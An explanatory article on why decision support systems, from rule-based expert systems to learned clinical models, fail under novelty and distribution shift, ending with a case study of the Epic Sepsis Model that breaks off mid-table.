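# Decision support systems in novel and uncertain conditions: why learned models fail, and when case-based, rough-set and fuzzy methods help

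## Decision support systems and the kinds of uncertainty they face

A decision support system is software that gives a person information or advice but leaves the decision to them. A doctor may consult one about a diagnosis or a dose, a forecaster about a storm warning, a manager about next month's production. Dutta, Wierenga and Dalebout (1997), in *Case-Based Reasoning Systems*, describe such systems as interactive programs for "semistructured and unstructured problems", roughly those that no fixed procedure can settle. Software that makes the decision itself, such as whether to approve a loan, is called decision automation. Power, Heavin and Keenan (2019), in *Decision Systems Redux*, trace both to work from around 1960. In 1960, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that machines do the routine evaluation while people handle "the very-low-probability situations", a plan that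 works only if somebody notices that a situation is improbable.

Early decision support systems ran on mathematical models and company records. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* describes how Michael Scott Morton had marketing and production managers use a computer display and a light pen to plan the manufacture of laundry equipment in 1966 and 1967. A decade later, the word "intelligent" was introduced for systems that make heavy use of artificial intelligence. Clyde Holsapple used it in the title of his 1977 doctoral thesis at Purdue University, and he and Andrew Whinston are usually credited with the term. Holsapple and Whinston (1985) argued that decision support would be the main use of artificial intelligence in management, because a system could store knowledge about how to reason alongside its data and models.

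In the 1980s that knowledge usually took the form of if-then rules. Engineers questioned specialists, wrote their answers as rules and called the result an expert system. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe one clear success, the program R1, which checked and completed customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. R1 eventually configured over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. Expanding it from about 750 rules to about 3,500 took more than 50 person-years, and roughly a third of the new rules dealt with new types of machine. *Intelligent decision support systems* (1992) places the successes of rule-based systems in "well structured, well understood decision situations", and computer orders fit that description.

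### Brittle rules and learned models

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not flag questions that fell outside it. One example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Within that field it performed as well as specialists in bacterial disease and better than practising physicians. But when a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but McCarthy expected the patient to die long before that because the diarrhoea was left untreated.

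MYCIN's rules linked organisms and symptoms to drugs. As Bobrow and colleagues point out, the program had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. Nothing in it could therefore show that its advice was incomplete, and it gave confident bad advice when the input was only partly familiar. When the input was a new organism missing from its vocabulary, such as the one behind Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response", so users could see that it was not giving advice.

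People often say that intelligent decision support systems rival experts on familiar problems and do poorly in novel or uncertain circumstances. This claim first described systems with hand-written rules, but people often apply it unchanged to the many newer systems that are learned models, whose parameters a computer fits to past examples. Learned models do fail on unfamiliar inputs, but for a different reason. A rule base fails where nobody wrote a suitable rule, while a learned model will normally return a number for any input in the right format, based on patterns in its training data. According to *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift*, developers typically train medical models on narrow patient populations that resemble the intended patients, and problems arise when the patients change. A specialist could have fixed a gap in MYCIN's rules by adding one about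 replacing lost fluids, whereas fixing a learned model generally requires new data.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertain" covers several situations, and a method that deals with one of them may do nothing for another.

Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from randomness aleatoric. A model might put a patient's risk of dying within five years at 0.3. According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a doctor could then say that of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 70 should be alive in five years and 30 should not, but nobody knows which group this patient will join. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that would remain if the modeller had unlimited examples and the best possible function, so a bigger dataset does not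 reduce it.

Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance from too little data, shrinks as data accumulate. Riley and colleagues built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack twice, once from 40,830 patients and once from a random 500 of them, of whom 35 had died. They then refitted each version on 10,000 resampled copies of its data (bootstrapping) to see how much the predictions varied. The small model gave one patient a risk of 0.24, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which is too wide to guide treatment. The choice of model adds to the uncertainty. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five types of model to data from the same 6,087 people with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The models estimated one person's risk as 0.00, 0.011, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.10, which fall on both sides of 0.02,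 the usual threshold for suspecting a clot.

Vagueness can remain even when all the facts are known. Suppose a nurse reads 38.9 °C on an accurate thermometer. More data would not settle whether the patient has a "high fever", because the category has no sharp boundary. A rule that starts at 39.0 °C would classify this patient differently from one who is only a tenth of a degree warmer.

Indiscernibility arises when two cases look identical in the recorded attributes, though their outcomes may differ. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* gives an example. Its model predicts allergic sensitization from blood markers, among them the antibody IgE, which it sorts into thirds, and eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. For people in the middle third with normal eosinophils the predicted probability is 0.443. The group is a mixture,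 and nothing in those two entries tells its members apart. The paper classes this as irreducible randomness. That is fair for the markers as recorded, but two people in the same third can have different IgE levels, and a finer measurement or another test might separate some of them. Indiscernibility belongs to the table of data, and a hospital can sometimes cure it by recording more. (The same table also shows ignorance: the entry for low IgE with very high eosinophils rests on 36 people.)

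### Novelty, and three methods older than today's models

Novelty is a separate problem, which arises when an input or situation is unlike anything in the training data, the case base or the rules. More records of the familiar kind will narrow the intervals that express ignorance, but they add no information about a disease absent from them all. A doctor also cannot rely on those intervals to show that a case is novel. Riley and colleagues caution that estimates of uncertainty may be unreliable when the data do not represent the setting where the model will be used. Ten thousand resampled models built from the same 500 patients can make very similar predictions about a kind of patient who was not among them.

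An unusual input may also be harmless. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out that some cases are unusual only in variables that don't affect the prediction. For example, an unusual postcode doesn't make a patient harder to diagnose if the diagnosis doesn't depend on postcode.

Three older methods address some of these kinds of uncertainty. Case-based reasoning is meant for new problems that resemble old ones. It retrieves similar past cases from a store called the case base and adapts their solutions. Dutta and colleagues reported that it had limited success in practice because suitable cases were often scarce and adapting their solutions was hard to standardize.

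Zdzisław Pawlak introduced rough sets in 1982 to deal with indiscernibility. A rough set describes a category by the cases that certainly belong to it and the cases that possibly do. A patient whose record matches those of both sick and healthy people falls into the boundary region between the two groups.

Fuzzy logic, which grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 work on fuzzy sets, addresses vagueness by letting a thing belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, a temperature of 38.9 °C might count as a high fever to degree 0.9, so a rule about high fever would apply almost fully.

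None of these methods readily handles an input unlike any on record. Designers also build hybrid systems, which combine a learned component with explicit cases, rules or equations, or combine several of these methods.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Novelty can concern a single patient. Distribution shift concerns the whole stream of them: it is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Inputs or conditions that the training data did not represent are off-distribution. With *x* for the inputs and *y* for the outcome, the standard kinds are these:

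| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*), the mix of inputs | P(*y* given *x*) | A clinic starts to receive older patients, but the same findings carry the same risk |
| Prevalence shift, or label shift | P(*y*), the share of each outcome | P(*x* given *y*) | A disease becomes rarer, but those who have it look as they did before |
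| Concept drift | P(*y* given *x*), the relation itself | Nothing need stay the same | The same finding comes to mean a different disease |

*Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* uses chest X-rays as an example of concept drift. Since 2020, certain patchy shadows that were once labelled bacterial pneumonia may be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia.

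Data can also shift because the way records are coded changes. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. In that period the hospital replaced an international list of about 13,000 diagnosis codes with its successor, which has about 68,000. The researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters to reduce the effect of the change, but the data still fell into two clusters, before and after the switch. Models that predicted death in hospital performed worse when trained on data from one period and tested on data from the other.

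Covariate shift and concept drift can be hard to tell apart. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* discusses moving a model from the same Boston hospital to a specialist heart centre, where patients may have higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. The paper classifies this as covariate shift and predicts that risk scores will rise without a matching rise in emergencies. But if the marker carried the same risk in both places, emergencies would rise too. If they do not, the relation between marker and outcome has changed, which is concept drift.

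### Measuring performance

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the usual measures on ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They used 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Doctors often treat a probability of 10 percent or more as high risk, which amounts to accepting up to nine needless major operations for each one that a patient needs. At that threshold the counts were:

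| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of malignant tumours that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95 percent. Specificity is the share of benign tumours that it does not flag, 296 of 460, or 64 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged tumours that are malignant, 414 of 578, or 72 percent.

A pure prevalence shift does not change sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated within a single outcome group, but it does change the positive predictive value. Suppose ADNEX were used in a clinic where one tumour in ten is malignant. Among 1,000 women, it would flag about 95 of the 100 with cancer and about 321 of the 900 without. With the same model, the share of correct alarms would drop from 72 to 23 percent.

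AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can miss serious faults. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for major surgery. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal this error. ADNEX ranked patients well but understated their risk, with 23 percent more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted probabilities. Models with similar AUROCs can also give different advice. The five blood-clot models that disagreed widely about one person all had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84.

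All the ADNEX figures come from external validation, which tests a model at a place or on a population not used to build it. The developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, while the 894 women in the validation group joined between 2015 and 2019. Internal validation, which reuses or holds back part of the original population, is easier but cannot show how well a model performs in a new one. Many published models have had little testing beyond internal validation. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 606 COVID-19 prognosis models that rated 545 at high risk of bias, so their reported accuracy is probably too high.

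## Why learned models fail on data unlike their training data

Developers fit a learned model by searching a large family of functions for the one with the lowest average error on past examples. For *n* patients with inputs *x* and outcomes *y*, the training algorithm looks for the function *h* that minimizes

(1/*n*) × [loss(*h*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*h*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Statisticians use the term empirical risk minimization for choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. This procedure does not distinguish patterns that come from the disease from those that come from the hospital's paperwork, so the model can use either kind if it lowers the average.

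The usual guarantee assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one source. A function's average error on them then settles near its long-run error on that source as the number of examples, *n*, grows. The algorithm picks the function that fits the examples best out of many, and some will fit well by luck, so the theory has to limit the gap between the two errors for the whole family of functions at once. The limit tightens with more data and loosens with a more flexible family. It gives no assurance about a different source, just as a poll of Boston, however large, gives none about Dallas. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues state the condition that training and test data must come from the same domain for the guarantee to hold.

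### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives a move from an old setting S to a new setting T. For yes-or-no predictions they proved that every function *h* in the family satisfies

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

The error on S is easy to estimate from held-back data. The distance *d* compares the inputs in the two settings by how often pairs of functions in the family disagree on them. Half of *d* is the largest difference, over all pairs, between a pair's disagreement rate on S and its rate on T. Measuring disagreement doesn't require outcomes, so a hospital can estimate *d* from unlabelled records. (The full theorem has a further term for sampling error in that estimate.) The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors on S and T for the best joint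 predictor, the function in the family that makes this sum lowest.

The proof starts from the fact that *h* can be wrong on the new data only where the best joint predictor is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on T exceeds their rate on S by at most ½ *d*. On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of *h* on T is therefore at most the sum of its error on S, ½ *d*, and the joint predictor's errors on S and T, which add up to λ.

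In practice the bound gives little reassurance. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. One of their networks correctly identified the source of 99.95 percent of the X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98 percent of those from Mount Sinai in New York. For a family that contains such a network and a constant function, ½ *d* is at least 0.999, so the bound allows an error of nearly 100 percent. The actual drop in performance was much smaller. A pneumonia model trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The bound is so loose because the distance counts every visible difference between the hospitals' X-rays, including many that have no bearing on pneumonia.

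*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that measuring λ usually requires at least some outcomes from the new setting. A team with plenty of those outcomes could measure the model's error directly. λ can also be large even when the distance is zero. Suppose two clinics see identical patients but define a disease differently, so that their diagnoses conflict for 30 percent of patients. Any function that is right about one of those patients at one clinic is wrong at the other, so λ is at least 0.3, and comparing the inputs would not reveal this.

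Engineers sometimes try to reduce the distance by training a network to represent both settings similarly, but this can increase λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the best achievable joint error was much higher on representations from one well-known method of this kind than on those from an ordinary pretrained network.

### The same alarm with fewer sick patients

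A fall in prevalence lowers the positive predictive value of an alarm, as it would for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. Take an alarm for a condition such as sepsis, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88, and use it on 10,000 patients in each of two hospitals:

| | 7 percent are ill | 2 percent are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alarms (60 percent of the ill) | 420 | 120 |
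| False alarms (12 percent of the rest) | 1,116 | 1,176 |
| Positive predictive value | 27 percent | 9 percent |

Nurses in the second hospital answer 1,296 alarms, nearly as many as the 1,536 in the first. But only about one in eleven of their alarms is for a sick patient, compared with more than one in four in the first hospital.

Of all the failures in this section, this one has the simplest repair. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give the standard formula for moving a risk from one prevalence to another. In terms of odds (the probability of illness divided by the probability of health), it is

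new odds = old odds × (odds of illness in the new population ÷ odds of illness in the old one)

When prevalence falls from 7 to 2 percent, the correction lowers a predicted risk of 27 percent to 9 percent, which matches the table. It requires knowing the new prevalence and assumes that sick patients look the same in both places. It also corrects only the stated probability, so ten in eleven alarms are still false.

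### Shortcuts that work only at the training site

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, which they named shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data without having the intended connection to it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe an example in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. Using the marks raised accuracy on the training data, but they would be missing when a doctor consulted the network before making a judgement.

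The hospital itself can be a shortcut. In the X-ray data, 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, against 1.2 percent of those from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that a "model" which ignored the picture and ranked patients by hospital alone would reach an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled images. Their real network, trained on both sources, reached 0.931 on the pool. Yet it managed only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so much of the pooled score must have come from telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from Indiana, which had taken no part in training, it scored 0.815. (The Indiana figure is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.)

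To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When 5 percent of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored higher on the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue, although other differences between the sites may have contributed to the original gap.

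Kina and Petersen studied a shortcut that can do more damage, because it can make a network miss patients who have not yet been treated. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on an X-ray. In the training images, 75 percent of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75 percent of the others did not. The researchers tested a standard network on two small sets of images. The AUROC was 0.995 on the set where every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, but 0.226 on the set where this was reversed. Random guessing would score about 0.5. On the reversed set, the network usually ranked a patient without a collapsed lung as more likely to have one than a patient who did.

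The network's scores still contained information about the disease, however. The researchers left the network unchanged and recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The AUROC was then 0.73 on both sets of images. This correction requires knowing in advance that drains are the problem, and knowing whether each new patient has one.

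### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

If a model relies on a shortcut because it improves the model's score on the training objective, a second model fitted to the same data should have the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues described a different failure, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Those models may behave very differently on data from other sources, and developers cannot tell from the test score which one they have.

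An epidemic is a simple example. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*, and early case counts can be used to estimate only this rate, not β and *D* separately. A rate of 0.2 fits both a slow disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and a fast one with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. At the peak, the model has about 30 percent of the population infected at once with the slow disease, but under 5 percent with the fast one. Fitting the model to the early curve by computer may give either answer, depending on the starting value of *D*.

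D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers that set some of their starting values, and they performed alike on the standard test. Their AUROCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras were calibrated clearly differently on the new one.

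The same team examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using five random starts for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test, all the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100. They then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests not directly used to diagnose kidney injury. The patients' kidneys were no different, but the scores fell and spread apart. In two versions that differed only in their random start, the changes moved many predictions across the alarm threshold, mostly for different patients or at different times. Hospitals order tests at particular hours for reasons such as ward rounds and staffing, and the versions relied on those habits to different degrees.

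When the training data leave open which patterns a model uses (underspecification), developers can remove an unwanted shortcut without losing accuracy on that data. Removing a shortcut that helps on the training data, by contrast, lowers accuracy there. In a preliminary trial, a version of the kidney model without time of day as an input did just as well on the ordinary test, though someone first had to suspect that the model was relying on it.

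### Confidence that grows with distance

A very common type of neural network assigns higher confidence to its predictions as inputs become less like its training data. These networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A model with a single such unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose it predicts a disease from one blood marker *x*, and every patient in the training data had a value between 0 and 10. It computes the score *s* = 0.5 × max(0, *x* − 4) − 2 and converts this to a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)):

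| Marker *x* | Score *s* | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 (highest in the training data) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.9999999 |

The model's confidence rises from moderate at the upper edge of the data to near certainty at 20, even though the training data included no patient with a value that high. This happens because the line fitted to patients between 4 and 10 continues upward. Real systems can receive values this extreme, for instance when a laboratory changes its units. A blood glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre is about 18 times the same reading in millimoles per litre.

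Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the general result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network of any size divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores are straight-line functions. An input that moves outward from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region and never leaves it. There, one class's lead over the others grows steadily, and its probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes' scores have exactly the same slope in the region. The toy model breaks that condition below 4, where its score is flat and the probability stays at 0.12. Hein and colleagues thought equal slopes hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

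A rule that refers low-confidence cases to a doctor will therefore miss these inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that the effect appears at larger inputs. The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't cover medical images, where pixel brightness is bounded. Networks can still be overconfident about strange images, but the theorem doesn't prove that they must be.

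Not every model behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close an input is to stored training examples. When an input is far from all of these examples, every score approaches zero, so with two classes each gets a probability near one half. The network still can't identify the right class, but a doctor can see from the probabilities that its prediction is uninformative. For ReLU networks that classify images, the researchers added random noise images to the training set and penalized confident predictions on them, which also lowered confidence on real images of unrelated kinds.

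### More data, and more varied data

Today's models train on far more data than those of 2018 or 2020, and broad training does help with some shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a network trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures where the animal's colour was a misleading clue. The network relied on colour when trained from scratch, but a copy pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animals themselves.

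Medicine has comparable models in pathology, called foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images and then adapted by other developers to particular diagnoses. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve of them under eleven realistic disturbances and found them consistently more robust than older networks. The gains from increasing model size diminished, though, and medium-sized models did as well as larger ones or better.

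These models also pick up which hospital an image came from, because laboratories stain tissue in slightly different ways. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 image patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others that a model represented most similarly, then divided the number with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, meaning that similar patches shared a cancer type more often than a medical centre. A newer version of Phikon scored lower than its predecessor (0.74 against 0.84). When a simple classifier built on this newer version chose the wrong cancer, more than 95 percent of the closest images that led to the error came from the patient's own medical centre, compared with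 the 20 percent expected by chance.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a recognizable signature does not prove that a model uses it for diagnosis. But Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) linked the signature to errors in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. They tested 20 models on about 100,000 patches from 34 centres, and mistakes increased when they deliberately tied diagnoses to centres in the training data. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Standardizing the stain colours and correcting the models' representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

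Kina and Petersen found a similar result when they repeated the chest-drain experiment with two medical foundation models, adding a small classifier to each. When the drain suggested the wrong diagnosis, the models' AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.57, much better than the older network's 0.23 but still far below the 0.90 and 0.89 they reached when the drain suggested the right one. Pretraining had given the classifiers better features, but relying on the drain still improved their performance on the new training images.

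Underspecification also persists in models trained on very large datasets, at least at the scale of 2020. D'Amour and colleagues adapted a network pretrained on 300 million images 30 times, each with a different random start. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracies was 0.09 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points, about twenty times as much, on photographs with badly degraded contrast.

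More data of the same kind can make predictions on later data worse. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on eight large tables, with up to about ten million rows, and tested most of them on later periods. Up to about a million rows, more data generally improved predictions for both the training period and the later one. Beyond that, the effect depended largely on the validation data, the held-back examples developers use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. When these examples came from the training period, simple neural networks predicting weather, flight delays and cooking times kept improving on that period while getting worse on the later one. When they came from nearer the time of use, performance on the later period generally held steady or improved. Boosted decision trees, another common kind of model, showed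 the same pattern more weakly.

In a further test, the researchers deliberately narrowed the training data. They used only late-spring data to predict July weather, and only data from March to December 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted air travel, to predict flight delays in 2024. As they added rows from these narrow periods, the predictions of a recent foundation model for tables eventually got worse, even though it also had some examples from closer to the test period.

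Larger and more varied training data, drawn from more hospitals, cameras or seasons, widen the range of conditions a model can handle. Models often cope with conditions slightly outside that range but can still fail further out. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) found this pattern in networks that write short programs. The networks succeeded mainly by interpolating between training examples, and any success beyond those examples tended to be brief. A clinic choosing a system therefore learns more from whether the training records include patients and equipment like its own than from how many records there are.

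### What no method can guarantee

Suppose every patient at a new clinic has a marker value of 20, and nobody in the old records exceeded 10. Perhaps all of the new patients are ill, or perhaps none are. The old records and the new test results are the same in both cases, so any fixed method, whether a neural network, a set of fuzzy rules or a search through past cases, will give the same answer in both and be wrong about every new patient in one of them.

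Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about learning without outcomes from the new setting. They considered three assumptions: that the inputs in the two settings are similar, that some single predictor does well in both, and that the relation between input and outcome is the same (covariate shift). If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two guarantee nothing. Researchers most often assume covariate shift, but it is a weak assumption. The clinic with the marker value of 20 satisfies it, since the old records contain no information about the relation at 20.

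A popular remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to the patients in the training data who most resemble the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this can greatly improve predictions on one task and make them much worse on another, even when nobody could tell the two tasks apart using the training data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

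Every method therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. Case-based reasoning relies on similar problems having similar solutions, and a fuzzy rule depends on the expert's knowledge still holding in the new place. These assumptions may well be better than a neural network's, particularly when they are based on physiology or physics, but the old records cannot confirm them.

Training on cases with known outcomes from the new setting can reduce a model's errors there. Ben-David and colleagues analysed models fitted to a weighted mixture of old and new cases, and showed that the distance between the settings matters less as the new cases get more weight. But chance variation strongly affects a model that relies heavily on a few new cases, so the best weight depends on how many there are and how much the settings differ. A clinic that has just installed a system usually has no such cases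 yet.

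## A sepsis alarm used in hospitals it was not built for

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that its developer fitted to records from three health systems and then offered to its other customers. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so a reliable warning a few hours ahead would be valuable.

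Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released version 1 of the alarm in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression. The software multiplies each input, such as a pulse, a laboratory result or a drug order, by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty discourages large weights during fitting, so an input gets one only if it improves the predictions substantially. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, with the same weights in every hospital.

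### Version 1 at Michigan

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of version 1 on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals, which had not supplied any of Epic's training data. An alarm meant a score of 6 or more at any time before sepsis began:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model raised an alarm in 18 percent of stays and still missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of its alarms were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it correctly identified.

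The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67 percent of cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) add in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

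Part of the gap arises because Epic and the Michigan team tested the model against different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in effect modeled when clinicians notice sepsis, and that they sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its own analysis.

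### Antibiotic orders as an input

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected it. The order works as a shortcut, like the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

To measure how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues varied the point at which they stopped counting scores in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

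| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79 percent | 16 percent |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38 percent | 8 percent |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20 percent | 5 percent |

The alarm in the last row was no better at finding patients with sepsis than choosing hospital stays at random. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, there was a sign that doctors had begun treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

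The antibiotics may not explain the whole drop, because patients' records contain less data early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1's AUROC fell by 0.15 rather than 0.09, which is consistent with a reliance on clinicians' orders, but sparse early data could account for more than half of Version 1's decline.

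University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A difference in sepsis prevalence alone would not change how well the model ranks patients, so something else must have differed between the hospitals. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

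### Version 2, tuned on each hospital's records

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees can represent combinations, such as a fast pulse that matters more when blood pressure is low. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function. Each hospital could now refit the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

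Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters in four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Each system tuned version 2 on its own history and then used it for live alerts, while version 1 ran unseen on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which version 2 caught 60 percent of sepsis cases in each:

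| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1 percent | 6.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.8 percent |
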